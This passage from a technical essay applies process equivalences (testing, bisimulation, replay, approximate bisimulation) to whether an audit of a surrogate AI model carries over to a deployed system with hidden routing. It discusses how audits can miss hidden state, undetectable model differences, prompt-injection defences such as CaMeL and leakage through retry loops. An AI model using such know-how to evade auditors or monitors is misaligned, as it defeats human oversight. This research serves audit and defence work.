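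The trace-by-trace version seems better for an auditor who has only a user's access, because it doesn't count differences that only someone with inside information could find. The more powerful tests suit cases where whoever settles the open choices might know what the tester is doing.

### A benchmark as a class of tests

The main objection to testing equivalence is that it is only as good as its set of tests. De Nicola and Hennessy define equivalence relative to a given set, which need not be large or well chosen. A benchmark is such a set, with each question and its grading rule as one test. Two models are equivalent on a benchmark of 500 questions marked right or wrong if they have the same probability of answering each question correctly. One might have memorised the answers, while the other can solve new problems of the same kind.

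Published comparisons often use only the total score, which is coarser still. A score out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it can sort AI systems into at most 501 groups. Two models that both score 80% have each failed 100 questions. If they have no failures in common, their results differ on 200 questions, or 40% of the benchmark.

An auditor who runs only some of the permitted tests can miss a difference that the full set would reveal. Of the 28 tests in the small family for P and Q, two reveal the faulty stop command. If the auditor picks ten at random, the probability of missing both is (18/28) × (17/27), or about 40%.

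De Nicola and Hennessy start with every test that one can write in the same language as the systems. They then replace this class with a small family of tests, but only after proving that it tells apart exactly the same systems. Benchmarks come with no such proof, so two systems that agree on 500 questions may still disagree on a 501st.

Defenders of testing equivalence can answer that every comparison relies on some class of tests, and that their definition at least requires the auditor to name that class. "The surrogate behaves like the product" is too vague to refute. A more specific claim is that S and D are equally likely to make a forbidden tool call in any text-only conversation of up to 20 messages from an unflagged account. A single conversation with clearly different rates would refute it. Readers can also see from the wording that the claim does not cover longer conversations,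 uploaded files or flagged accounts.

Naming the class of tests also makes it easier to see what is missing from it. De Nicola and Hennessy advise choosing tests to suit the kind of system, and mention that tests for a language that can express real time should be able to take time into account. For example, anyone who knew that Claude Code treated idle sessions differently could have seen from a description of the class that no test included an hour's pause.

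A user's way of interacting with the product can count as a test. If the surrogate and the deployed system were equivalent for a class of tests that included all the ways people use the product, the auditor's findings would carry over to all those users.

Such a class is far too large to run in full, so auditors have to sample from it. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 tests at random and finds no difference on any of them. If each test is run often enough to reveal a difference reliably, the auditor can be 95% confident that another test drawn the same way would have less than about a 0.3% chance of telling the systems apart. This result helps predict whether the systems will match in ordinary use, provided the sample resembles that use and the tests can reach the situations users get into. It offers much weaker protection against an attacker, who can search for tests on which the systems differ.

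## Bisimulation: matching the systems state by state

Must-tests expose a faulty stop command because the agent can get into a state that refuses the very next action. They can miss hidden state that leaves the next action open but has already settled a later one. The session-routing example has hidden state of this kind. Leave out the probabilities for now and treat the service's choice of model as an open choice. Write a for the opening of the session, with its greeting, b for the user's request, c for compliance and d for refusal. The surrogate and the deployed system are then

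S = a.(b.c + b.d)

D = a.b.c + a.b.d

S chooses when the user makes the request. D has already chosen by the time the user reads the greeting.

No must-test separates S from D. Two systems pass the same must-tests exactly when they have the same failures, meaning what each can refuse after each trace, and S and D do. After a, both accept only b. After a and b, each can be in a state that accepts only c or in one that accepts only d. After c or d, both have finished. Van Glabbeek also gives the observer a panel of lamps that shows which actions an idle system would accept next, but the records from this panel are the same for S and D too.

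But D can greet the user in a state from which no request will succeed, and S cannot. Detecting this difference requires comparing the states the systems pass through as well as the actions they offer.

### The definition and the game

A bisimulation between S and D is a set of pairs, each made up of a state s of S and a state t of D, that meets three conditions:

- The two starting states form one of the pairs.
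- If (s, t) is a pair and s has a step to s′, then t has a step with the same label to some t′ such that (s′, t′) is also a pair.
- The same holds with the roles of s and t exchanged.

S and D are bisimilar if such a set exists. To prove that they are, it is enough to write down one set and check each pair's steps, without listing any traces.

The definition is easier to use as a game between two players, called the attacker and the defender. The game begins in the starting states of the two systems. In each round, the attacker picks either system and takes a step in it, and the defender must take a step with the same label in the other. Play continues from the two new states. Under the rules that Bisping and colleagues use, a player who cannot move loses, and the defender wins if play goes on forever. The systems are bisimilar exactly when the defender can always win.

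The attacker wins the game on S and D in three rounds. In D, the attacker takes the step a that leads to the model that will refuse. The defender must answer with the only a step in S. The attacker then switches to S and takes the step b that leads to compliance. The defender must answer with b in D, where only refusal can follow. The attacker takes c in S, and the defender cannot match it in D.

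If the attacker could not switch systems mid-game, the game would check only whether one system can imitate the other, a relation called simulation. Two systems can each imitate the other and still differ in a way that worries an overseer. The agents P = start.(work + stop) and Q = start.(work + stop) + start.work are an example. Q can imitate P because it contains everything in P. P can imitate Q because a state that accepts both "work" and "stop" can copy one that accepts only "work". An attacker who may switch plays "start" in Q to reach the state that accepts only "work", then moves to P and plays "stop". The defender loses because Q cannot match that move.

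### Formulas and the spectrum of equivalences

Whenever the attacker can win, there is also a statement that is true of one system and false of the other. Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner devised a small logic for such statements. In this logic, ⟨a⟩φ means that the system can take a step labelled a to a state where φ holds. One can join formulas with "and" and negate them with "not", written ¬. The formula

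⟨a⟩¬⟨b⟩⟨c⟩

is true of D and false of S. Read aloud, it says: "The session can open in such a way that a request can no longer lead to compliance." It also records the attacker's winning play. The attacker took a in D, switched systems, which gives the "not", and then took b and c in S.

Hennessy and Milner proved that two systems are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas, provided that each state has only finitely many possible steps. An auditor who establishes bisimilarity can therefore apply to the deployed system any finding about the surrogate that the logic can express, including findings about what remains possible at a given moment. Without the finiteness condition, systems that satisfy the same formulas may not be bisimilar. For example, one agent might choose at the start to retry a task any finite number of times, while another can also choose to retry forever.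 No finite formula distinguishes them, but they are not bisimilar.

Restricting the formulas gives the weaker equivalences. Van Glabbeek arranged eleven notions from the literature in a "linear time – branching time spectrum", ordered by how many systems each one separates, with trace equivalence at the bottom and bisimulation at the top. Bisping and colleagues describe the notions in between by what a distinguishing formula may contain, such as how deeply it may nest "not" and how many steps it may mention under a "not". The table applies four of the notions to the two examples.

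| Notion | What its formulas may contain | P and Q | S and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace equivalence | A sequence of steps | Same | Same |
| Must-testing, for these systems | A sequence of steps, then a list of single steps that cannot follow | Different | Same |
| Simulation in both directions | Steps and "and", but no "not" | Same | Different |
| Bisimulation | Steps, "and" and "not" in any combination | Different | Different |

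Must-testing separates P from Q with ⟨start⟩¬⟨stop⟩, which has one step after the "not". The formula for S and D has two steps there, which is more than must-testing allows. Simulation manages without "not" by using the fact that S, once the session is open, can still go either way:

⟨a⟩(⟨b⟩⟨c⟩ and ⟨b⟩⟨d⟩).

Must-testing and simulation each separate a pair of systems that the other treats as equal, so the notions of equivalence in the spectrum cannot all be ranked from weakest to strongest. If an auditor rules out one kind of difference, the systems may still differ in the other way. Bisping and colleagues' algorithm takes two finite systems and finds the weakest notions that separate them, with a formula for each. Someone who knows both systems can use it to see what kind of difference there is before deciding whether it matters.

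### Bisimulation with probabilities

When steps are random, having a matching step isn't enough, because the probabilities must match too. Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing*, introduced the version that most later work builds on. Put all the states of S and D together and sort them into classes. The sorting is a probabilistic bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same class have the same label and satisfy

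τ(s, C) = τ(t, C) for every class C,

where τ(s, C) is the total probability of moving from s into any state of C. If the tester can choose among several inputs, the equation must hold for each input. S and D are bisimilar if some sorting of this kind puts their starting states in the same class.

Only the total probability of moving into each class matters. Suppose a service sends 30% of its sessions to one server and 70% to another, and the servers run identical copies of a model. Their matching states belong to the same classes, so the split doesn't affect later behaviour, and the service is bisimilar to one with a single server.

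If both systems are written out in full, a computer can find the classes by repeatedly splitting groups of states. In the session-routing example, it begins by grouping states with the same label. The three greeting states, two from the deployed system and one from the surrogate, start in one group. They lead to compliance with probability 1, 0 and ½, so the group splits into three. The deployed system's starting state leads to each of the first two groups with probability ½, while the surrogate's always leads to the third, so the starting states are then split into different classes. The systems are therefore not bisimilar, although every transcript has the same probability under both.

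The method is fast, even for systems with open choices and no probabilities, where comparing traces is hard. A provider that has rewritten its serving software could look for a bisimulation between the old and new versions and, if it finds one, skip comparing their traces. The provider would still need accurate models of both versions, which outside auditors rarely have.

### Replay from a saved state

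Larsen and Skou also asked what an outside observer would have to do to detect a failure of bisimilarity. *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes* (van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues, 2005) describes the tester as someone at a black box with one button per action. When the tester presses a button, either the button goes down and the box moves to a new hidden state, or the button doesn't move and the box has refused the action. The tester may also save the box's state at any time and restore it later. The theory treats this replay as making several copies of the box in its current state and experimenting on each one independently.

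The probability that state x passes a test t follows from two rules. To pass "press a, then run t", the box must accept a and then pass t from whichever state it reaches, so the probability is an average over those states. To pass two tests on two copies, it must pass both, so

P(x, t₁ · t₂) = P(x, t₁) × P(x, t₂).

Van Breugel and colleagues prove that two states are bisimilar exactly when they pass every test of this form with the same probability. If the states are not bisimilar, then for any ε above zero, one state passes some test with probability at least 1 − ε and the other passes it with probability at most ε. Such a test may reach this reliability by running many copies and counting how many succeed.

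These results require that each action in each state lead to a single set of probabilities, so that only the tester's choices are left open, and that the copies make their random draws independently. Larsen and Skou's theorem also required all transition probabilities to be whole multiples of some fixed minimum, which ensures that no possible step is too rare for replays to find. Van Breugel and colleagues removed this requirement and extended the result to systems with a continuum of states. But a language model can give some continuations a probability of one in a billion, and finding a difference that depends on one of those would take an impractical number of replays.

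Deng and Feng (2017), in *Probabilistic Bisimilarity as Testing Equivalence*, give a simpler proof for finite systems, which makes it clear why replays reveal more than fresh runs do. Suppose a step leads to one of n hidden states with probabilities w₁, …, wₙ, and a later test succeeds from these states with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. A fresh run can reveal only the average, w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ. If the tester instead makes m copies on reaching the hidden state, all m succeed with probability

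w₁p₁ᵐ + … + wₙpₙᵐ.

If the pᵢ are all different and above zero, the tester can use the results for m = 1, 2, …, n to solve for every wᵢ, the probability that the system was in hidden state i. Much of the proof constructs a test that gives the hidden states different success probabilities.

In the session-routing example, suppose a system passes the test if it complies with the request. If we copy the surrogate after the greeting and test each copy, the probability that all the copies comply is ½ for one copy, ¼ for two and ⅛ for three. For the deployed system, the probability is ½ in all three cases because the copies share one hidden model. The two systems' transcripts match because the probabilities are the same for a single copy.

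Suppose an auditor saves the state just after the opening reply and makes the same request from it five times. The deployed system gives the same answer all five times, because it flipped its coin before the state was saved. The surrogate flips a new coin on each replay, so the other four answers match the first with probability (½)⁴ = 1/16. An auditor who guesses "deployed" whenever the answers agree is right 31 times in 32, the same as with five requests in one session.

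Cheung and colleagues' reset button can only start fresh sessions. Starting five of them doesn't help, because either system flips a new coin in each session.

Replay can be difficult on a real product. If an auditor resends the visible transcript and asks for another continuation, the service may treat it as a new session and choose a route again. The deployed system then gives the same mixture of answers as the surrogate.

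| What the auditor does five times | Deployed system: all five answers agree | Surrogate: all five answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a fresh session and makes the request | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Restores the full state saved after the greeting, then makes the request | 1 | 1/16 |
| Resends the transcript, and the service chooses a route again | 1/16 | 1/16 |

An auditor who mistook resending the text for replay would conclude that the two systems behave the same even under replay. Proper replay requires restoring everything that can affect later behaviour, which may include the chosen route, stored memory, files, account flags and timers. Resending the text of a Claude Code session would not have restored the earlier reasoning that the bug had deleted. Usually only the provider can take a snapshot of all this state, and even the provider can't unsend an email that an agent has sent.

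Restoring too much causes the opposite error. If the snapshot includes the random number generator and every replay continues from the same point in its sequence, the surrogate will also give five identical answers. Each replay must start from the same hidden state but use fresh randomness.

### When equal transcripts are enough

Some systems don't need state-by-state matching. Van Glabbeek notes, crediting David Park, that all the equivalences in the spectrum coincide for deterministic processes. A process is deterministic in this sense if its visible history determines its state. It may still behave randomly, as long as the outcome of each random choice is visible.

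A fixed language model can satisfy this condition even if it samples its tokens at random. Suppose it always runs with the same weights and settings, has no memory outside the conversation, and shows every token it will later read, apart from a system prompt that never changes. The state after any exchange is then the text so far. The next token is random, but once it appears, the previous state and that token together determine the new state.

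For two systems of this kind, equal trace probabilities on all inputs already give bisimilarity. Pair the states that S and D reach after the same history w. Given the next input, the probability that the next visible event is e equals

P(we) / P(w),

where we is the history w followed by e. Both probabilities on the right are the same for S and D, so the next event is equally likely in both. After it, each system is in the one state that the longer history allows, and those two states form a pair as well. Every step therefore has its match.

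Resending the transcript is then a genuine replay, because there is no other state to restore. An auditor who runs a compressed model and its original on their own machines with fixed settings can compare the two by their transcripts alone. This is still demanding, because "all inputs" covers far more conversations than anyone could run.

Both systems must meet the condition. In the session-routing example, only the surrogate does, because its coin flip shows immediately in its answer, while the deployed system can be in either of two states after the same greeting. If the deployed system named the chosen model in its greeting, the visible history would determine its state too, and the difference between the systems would appear in ordinary transcripts. In products built on a fixed model, the condition can fail because of hidden routing, memory carried over from other sessions, or concealed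 reasoning that the model later rereads.

### Does bisimulation ask for too much?

Critics say bisimulation separates systems that nobody could tell apart. *Bisimulation Can't Be Traced* (Bloom, Istrail and Meyer, 2003) makes this argument about CCS, Milner's language for describing communicating programs. It presents two simple programs that are not bisimilar, although swapping one for the other anywhere in a CCS program has no visible effect.

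Kwiatkowska and Norman (1998), in *A Testing Equivalence for Reactive Probabilistic Processes*, raise the objection for probabilistic systems, using a pair with the same structure as the session-routing example. One process flips a coin before a visible action and the other flips it afterwards. The action doesn't affect how the coin lands, so they argue that the processes should count as equivalent. They trace their disagreement with Larsen and Skou to the practice of running the same test on several copies. They think a test should measure what would happen in a single run under different conditions, so they allow copies only if the tester presses a different button first on each one.

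This compromise still detects some hidden state. Suppose a service allows one question per session, either medical or legal, and secretly picks one of two models at random. In version one, one model is careful about both subjects and the other is careless about both. In version two, one model is careful only about medical questions and the other only about legal ones. Either question gets a careful answer half the time in both versions, so the transcripts have the same probabilities. If the tester copies the session after the draw and asks a different question in each copy, both answers are careful half the time in version one and never in version two. Kwiatkowska and Norman's equivalence separates a pair with this structure, but treats the early and late coin flips as the same.

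The stricter notion is still worth keeping because a proof of bisimilarity also establishes equivalence under every coarser notion in the spectrum, so the auditor needn't know in advance which observers will matter. *Unifying the Linear Time-Branching Time Spectrum of Strong Process Semantics* (De Frutos Escrig, Gregorio Rodríguez and colleagues, 2013) quotes Tony Hoare describing a similar role for CCS, although his own theory treats many more systems as equal. Hoare explained that CCS was meant as a framework for a family of models, each of which could treat more systems as equal but could not separate any that CCS already treated as equal.

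The objection is much stronger when an auditor takes a failure of bisimilarity as evidence of a practical difference. S and D are not bisimilar, but the difference will never affect a user who makes one request and cannot replay. Bisimilarity may also fail because of a tiny difference in one probability, which ε-bisimulation addresses. An auditor who finds that two systems are not bisimilar should look at the formula or test that distinguishes them and ask whether anyone who deals with the product could carry it out.

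Sometimes a user could, for example if the product lets users branch a conversation and branching copies the full hidden state. Suppose someone branches a session five times after the greeting and makes the same forbidden request in each branch. The probability that at least one branch complies is 31/32 on the surrogate but only ½ on the deployed system, because there all five branches share one model. An audit of the surrogate would therefore greatly overstate the risk from branching a single session, even though the two systems produce ordinary transcripts with the same probabilities.

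## What different observers can tell apart

A user who branches a session after the greeting can find a difference between S and D that no reader of transcripts would see. Each notion of equivalence suits an observer with particular powers, so an auditor can choose one by asking what people will be able to do with the deployed system. Some security researchers already work this way. In *Discovering ePassport Vulnerabilities using Bisimilarity*, Horne and Mauw (2020) point out that the choice of equivalence can control what an attacker can test, and therefore which attacks an analysis can find.

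### From reading logs to reading weights

The table lists seven powers, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What the observer can do | Equivalence it calls for | Example with an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs of other people's sessions | Trace equivalence for the inputs those people chose | An investigator reads last month's transcripts after a complaint |
| Choose each input after seeing the last reply | Trace equivalence for every possible script | A tester rewords a request that the model refused |
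| Notice refusals and delays | Testing equivalence, with waiting times among the labels | A user guesses from a slow reply that a different model is answering |
| Start many sessions | Trace equivalence for whole groups of sessions | A customer opens ten sessions on one account |
| Replay from a saved state | Probabilistic bisimulation | A user branches a conversation, and the service copies its full state |
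| Combine the system with other software | A congruence (explained below) | A developer puts an agent inside a retry loop |
| Read the weights | Identical weights and software | A researcher downloads an open model |

Observers can differ even within one row. Among the notions Bisping and colleagues compare, "failures" record only what a system can refuse at the end of a run, while "failure traces" also record refusals along the way. Failure traces suit a user who gets no response to "stop" and then tries "pause". An observer can also learn a lot from delays. Horne and Mauw mention earlier attacks that exploited differences in how quickly passports of different nationalities respond.

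Replay is an ordinary tool for people who build agents. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a programming language in which a program can fork a conversation, try a prompt and return to the saved point. In one example, the program gives a model instructions for extracting postcodes, then handles three addresses in separate forks so that none affects the others. This kind of fork copies the conversation but not any hidden state the provider keeps elsewhere.

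Replay has limits. Ulidowski's *Equivalences on Observable Processes* distinguishes local experiments, such as trying an action, noticing a refusal or copying the system, from a global experiment that combines the results of every possible run. It rejects the global experiment as impossible to carry out. Without that experiment, the finest equivalence an observer can establish is coarser than bisimulation.

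The theorem that makes replay as powerful as bisimulation depends on the system's choices being random. The surrogate from the session-routing example, S = a.(b.c + b.d), is not bisimilar to S + a.b.c, which can also open in a state where it is already bound to comply. Suppose a tester copies a session after the greeting, makes the request in twenty copies, and all twenty comply. The session may have been bound to comply, or each copy may have been free to refuse and happened not to. If each free copy decides by a fair coin flip, the chance that all twenty comply is about one in a million, so the tester can be confident that the session was bound to comply. If the choice has no probabilities attached, no number of copies can rule out that they were free to refuse.

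The observer at the bottom of the table can tell two models apart even when they behave identically, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the file but not the function it computes. But the powers in the table do not form a strict ranking. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can replay it at will and still know nothing about the router on the provider's own service.

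### When the auditor leaves out a power

Suppose an auditor certifies that S and D give the same results on a class of tests. If an attacker can run a test outside that class, the certificate gives no information about what will happen.

Suppose the deployed system in the session-routing example instead flips its hidden coin once per account, while the surrogate still flips a coin for each request. An auditor who opens a new account for every session and makes one request in each will find that both systems comply half the time, and the transcripts will have the same probabilities however many accounts the auditor opens. These results are correct for users who never return to an account. But if a user makes one request in each of ten sessions on the same account, the deployed system will comply with all ten half the time, and the surrogate about once in a thousand times, as with ten requests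 in one session in the original example.

### Equivalence inside a larger system

Developers build AI models into products that the auditor may never see. Write C[S] for the system that results from putting S inside some surrounding software C. An equivalence ~ is a congruence if

S ~ D implies C[S] ~ C[D]

for every C of a stated kind. If an auditor establishes a congruence between S and D, the result also covers every product of that kind built around them.

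Some plausible comparisons are not congruences, including comparison by complete runs, which are runs that end because the agent can do nothing more. The agents P = start.(work + stop) and Q = start.(work + stop) + start.work have the same complete runs, "start, work" and "start, stop". Under a supervisor that blocks "work", P still always reaches "stop", but Q can enter the state that accepts only "work" and get stuck there. This makes "start" alone a complete run of Q but not of P. Comparing what each agent can refuse would reveal this difference before the supervisor is added.

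Bisimilarity can fail in the same way if the language allows complicated surroundings. *A Bisimilarity Congruence for the Applied pi-Calculus* (2018) concerns a language for describing security protocols. The paper gives an example of two processes that are equal under the language's usual form of bisimilarity but differ once they are part of a larger server. Processes that are equal under a stricter form, quasi-open bisimilarity, stay equal in any surroundings the language can express. Researchers can then prove a property of a small protocol once and reuse the proof in larger protocols that contain it.

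Garby and colleagues describe a comparable failure in software for AI agents. CaMeL, a leading defence against malicious instructions hidden in the data an agent reads, tracks secrets inside a program, but an ordinary retry loop around that program could turn a leak of one bit per run into a leak of the whole secret. Garby and colleagues prove a guarantee for every program in their own language, including agents that write and run code.

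Whether S and D count as equivalent depends on the kind of software surrounding them. If that software can save and restore the full state of S, for example, then S and D must be equivalent under replay. An equivalence proved only for software that sends and receives messages isn't enough.

### The electronic passport dispute

Researchers who studied electronic passports reached opposite conclusions because they made different assumptions about the observer. More than 150 countries issue passports with a chip that follows ICAO 9303, a standard of the UN's civil aviation agency. The standard requires "unlinkability", which means that an unauthorised person should not be able to use the chip to track the holder, even without reading any personal data.

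In the standard's original protocol, Basic Access Control (BAC), the border reader scans the printed page and derives secret keys from it. These keys are the same at every crossing. The chip then sends a random number by radio, and the reader returns it in an encrypted message, with a code that only someone with the keys could have produced. The chip sends an encrypted reply if the code and the number are both right, and an error message if either is wrong.

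One version of the French passport sent different error messages for the two failures, so an attacker who had intercepted one session could recognise that passport from then on. Nobody disputed this flaw. The dispute was about passports, such as the British ones, that send the same error message for both failures.

Both sides defined unlinkability by comparing two systems. In the real system, a passport can take part in any number of sessions. In the ideal one, each passport takes part in only one session, so there are no two sessions to link. BAC is unlinkable if no observer can tell the two systems apart.

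In 2010, Arapinis and colleagues claimed that the two systems were bisimilar for British passports. Filimonov, Horne and colleagues write in *Breaking Unlinkability of the ICAO 9303 Standard for e-Passports using Bisimilarity* that no proof of this exists, and that a bug in the verification tool ProVerif added to the confusion.

In *A method for unbounded verification of privacy-type properties*, Hirschi, Baelde and Delaune (2017) used trace equivalence instead and proved that BAC is unlinkable. Their attacker can intercept, alter and forge messages in any number of sessions, but they compare only one run at a time. For every run of either system, the other must have a run that looks the same to the attacker. They rejected bisimilarity as very restrictive because it might lead to reports of attacks that nobody could carry out.

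Filimonov and colleagues went back to bisimilarity and showed in 2019 that the original claim was false. Their attacker can also choose, partway through a run, which reader receives a message. Suppose that two readers hold the keys of the same passport, which has just sent its random number. In the real system, the attacker can pass the number to either reader, and the passport will accept the answer that comes back. In the ideal system, only one reader ever gets a given passport's keys, so at most one of the two can succeed. In outline, a formula that Horne and Mauw use to separate the systems is

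⟨set-up⟩(⟨reader 1⟩⟨accepted⟩ and ⟨reader 2⟩⟨accepted⟩).

It has the same form as the simulation formula for the session-routing example. Horne and Mauw confirm that simulation is enough here and the stronger condition, bisimulation, isn't needed.

No single run can show both halves of the formula. If reader 1 succeeds in a run of the real system, the ideal system has a matching run in which reader 1 has the right keys from the start, and the same is true for reader 2. Trace equivalence lets us choose the matching run after seeing the whole real run, but in the bisimulation game the defender must decide who holds which keys before the attacker picks a reader.

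Both mathematical results are correct, and Filimonov and colleagues accept the proof by Hirschi and colleagues on its own terms. Horne and Mauw report a demonstration, using a modified reader and a modified passport, that an attacker can exploit the difference between the results. A border reader may keep a passport's keys after the holder has walked on. An attacker who relays messages between that reader and a nearby passport can tell from the response whether it is the same passport. The attack works only while the reader's session stays open. The aviation agency confirmed that an attacker could learn that somebody had recently passed through a check, but stressed that the attack would not disclose the personal data on the chip.

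The agency also pointed to a newer protocol, PACE, which protects the data better. Horne and Mauw found a similar weakness in PACE. Hirschi and colleagues had already found a different one using trace equivalence, but exploiting it requires two genuine readers to take an active part, while Horne and Mauw's attack requires only one.

The demonstration is strong evidence that bisimilarity had found a real problem, but it does not prove that traces could never have revealed it. The attacker in the demonstration knows that the passport is not next to the reader, and the original model has no label for this. Horne and Mauw acknowledge that one version of their attack needs the bisimulation game partly because of this gap. With a label for location, the difference might have appeared in traces, in line with Vardi's argument for better records. Bisimilarity exposed the difference before anyone had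 thought to add that label.

Hirschi and colleagues still had reason to worry about false alarms. Horne notes in a timeline of the dispute that diff-equivalence, a strict comparison that ProVerif uses, will always find false attacks on unlinkability. The result also depends on which systems are compared. DeepSec, a tool for checking trace equivalence over a few sessions, found an attack on BAC in one model and none in another. Horne and Mauw object that the attack it found could confirm that two sessions involved different passports, but never that they involved the same one. Later work has left the dispute open. In *Proving Unlinkability using ProVerif through Desynchronised Bi-Processes*, Baelde, Debant and Delaune keep trace equivalence and say they do not aim to debate how to model unlinkability.

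Encrypting the error message so that it looks like a successful reply might fix this. Horne and Mauw say they have a proof that the real and ideal versions of BAC are then bisimilar, provided that nothing happens afterwards. But a real passport sends personal data only after a successful check, so an attacker could still tell whether the check succeeded. Even a congruence would not cover this case, because the extra steps happen inside the passport and depend on a result that the smaller model kept hidden. An audit has the same gap if it covers a chatbot's hidden safety check but not what the product does next.

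### Observers with limited computing time

In all the notions so far, a test counts even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to run. Cryptographers put a limit on computing time into the definition. Let A be an observer who faces either S or D and guesses which it is. The advantage of A is

Adv(A) = |P(A guesses "D" when facing D) − P(A guesses "D" when facing S)|.

The systems also depend on a size n, such as the length of a secret key. They are computationally indistinguishable if every observer that runs in time polynomial in n has a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if, for every fixed positive k, it is below 1/nᵏ once n is large enough.

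The best advantage an observer with unlimited time can get from a single run is the total variation distance, but with limited time it can be far smaller. Suppose one service publishes a million truly random bits, while another uses a cryptographic generator to expand a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits. The second service can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. An observer with unlimited time could check every seed and would almost always guess correctly which service produced the bits, so the total variation distance is very close to 1. But if the generator is secure, no observer with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance.

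Computational indistinguishability usually rests on an unproved assumption, here that the generator is secure, while a proof of exact equivalence needs none. It also describes systems of growing size, but a deployed model has a fixed size, so an auditor would need a numerical bound. For example, the bound could state that no observer with a million queries and a day on a specified computer has an advantage above 0.01 in telling the surrogate from the deployed system.

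If no observer has an advantage above ε in one session, then the advantage over q sessions is at most qε. We can show this by replacing q sessions of D with sessions of S one at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of guessing "D" by at most ε, so replacing all q sessions changes it by at most qε. This argument assumes that sessions do not affect each other and that an observer could efficiently simulate the remaining ones. A negligible advantage therefore stays negligible over any polynomial number of sessions. If ε is 0.001, the bound reaches 1 after a thousand sessions and no longer limits the advantage.

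How quickly an observer can approach that bound depends on the kind of difference, as two examples with the same single-session advantage of 0.001 show. If S never leaks a password and D leaks one in 0.1% of sessions, a thousand sessions of D have a 63% chance of including at least one leak. If S complies with a request 50% of the time and D 50.1%, an observer needs about a million sessions to guess correctly 84% of the time.

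Cryptographers count any advantage that isn't negligible as a successful attack. Horne and Mauw apply this standard to a further weakness of PACE. Passports reveal which variants of the protocol they support, so in an airport with many kinds of passport, an attacker can link sessions somewhat more accurately than by guessing.

Limited computing time also restricts what an auditor of AI models can rule out. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that one model can differ from another in ways that no tester with limited computing time can find by querying them.

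### Giving auditors more access than attackers

An auditor can have more access than an attacker. A provider can let an auditor inspect the weights, read the router's records and restore saved sessions, while the public gets only a chat window. If S and D are equivalent for an observer who can do everything an attacker can, they are equivalent for the attacker too.

Extra access can replace a great deal of testing. In the original session-routing example, an observer cannot tell the two systems apart with any number of fresh one-request sessions, but can usually do so with a few replays, and always by checking the router's records once.

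Access to a model's probabilities helps in a similar way. Suppose a model's first token determines whether it complies, and the probability of complying is 50% for S and 50.1% for D. An auditor who sees only the answers needs about a million of them to tell S and D apart fairly reliably. An auditor who can read the probability of each possible next token needs one query to each model.

Access to the weights helps an auditor most when the surrogate and the deployed model are supposed to have identical weights. The auditor can compare the two files directly, and a match rules out any hidden difference in the weights. Distilled and compressed models have different weights from the original, and there is no general method for telling from two large sets of weights whether the models behave the same. The auditor then has to test their behavior, though with better tools than an attacker has.

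More access of one kind does not make up for less of another. An auditor with the weights but no customer account cannot test what happens when a user returns to the same account after an hour. An auditor may also get a different version of the product from the one attackers will use, as METR did when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

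## Approximate equivalence: how small differences grow

Compressing a model shifts almost every next-token probability a little, and distillation usually shifts them further. These shifts break exact probabilistic equivalence. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* that an infinitesimal change to one transition probability can make two bisimilar systems count as different. For learned systems, an auditor can at best show that S and D are close, and must then work out how much a small difference between them can grow over a long run.

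### A tolerance for each step

An ε-bisimulation matches states as an ordinary bisimulation does, but each step may miss its match by a probability of up to ε. Take a set R of pairs of states, where the order within a pair doesn't matter. For any set A of states, write R(A) for all the states that R pairs with a member of A. Bian and Abate call R an ε-bisimulation if the two states in every pair (s, t) have the same label and satisfy

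τ(t, R(A)) ≥ τ(s, A) − ε for every set A of states.

Whatever s may do next, if s does it with probability p, then t does something that matches it with probability at least p − ε. When ε = 0, this is exact bisimulation.

When the visible text determines each language model's state, we can pair the states that S and D reach after the same text. The smallest ε that works for this pairing is the largest total variation distance between the two models' next-token probabilities after any text they can reach.

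Bian and Abate prove that if S and D are ε-bisimilar, the total variation distance between their traces after k steps is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

Spork and colleagues' restatement of the definition makes the reason easier to see. One can run two ε-bisimilar systems side by side and link their random draws so that each system keeps its own probabilities, but their next states form a pair with probability at least 1 − ε. Paired states have the same labels, and the states stay paired for all k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. The two transcripts therefore differ with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, and the probability of any set of traces differs between the two systems by no more than that.

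The table gives the bound for ε = 0.001.

| Steps | Largest possible trace distance | Best observer guesses right, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 50.5% |
| 100 | 0.095 | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 81.6% |

A difference of 0.1 percentage points per step can grow to 1% over ten steps, 9.5% over a hundred and 63% over a thousand. If a step is one token, a thousand steps is one long answer. To keep the total distance below 0.01 over that length, the per-step difference ε would have to be about 0.00001. Counting whole messages as steps reduces the number of steps, but each step then needs a larger tolerance.

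No better bound holds for all systems. In an example like the one Bian and Abate use to prove this, S never makes a forbidden tool call, while D makes one with probability ε at each step until it has made one. The systems are ε-bisimilar, and after k steps D has made the call with probability exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.001, 63% of D's thousand-step runs contain a forbidden call.

For a particular pair of systems, the true difference may be much smaller than the bound. Bian and Abate also model the weather at a resort, where the chance of rain depends on humidity and on whether it rained the day before. They replace the continuous humidity scale with 1,000 levels and calculate the probability of two rainy days in a row within the next three days. The simplified model gives 0.3654, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003. The exact answer is 0.3658, so the actual error is about a seventh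 of the guaranteed maximum.

The bound rises to 1 as run length grows without limit, so it no longer restricts how much D and S can differ. In the forbidden-call example, D eventually makes the call with probability 1 and S does so with probability 0, however small ε is.

Most agent sessions end, though, so their average length can replace a fixed horizon. Spork and colleagues cite a control theory result that the probabilities of ever making the forbidden call differ by at most ε times the expected number of steps until the call happens or becomes impossible. If S takes 40 steps on average to reach that point and ε is 0.001, the probabilities differ by at most 0.04, even if a few sessions run to thousands of steps. The result requires the labels to show when the call has become impossible, so it does not apply to the forbidden-call example, where S could never make the call.

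### Close transcripts and distant states

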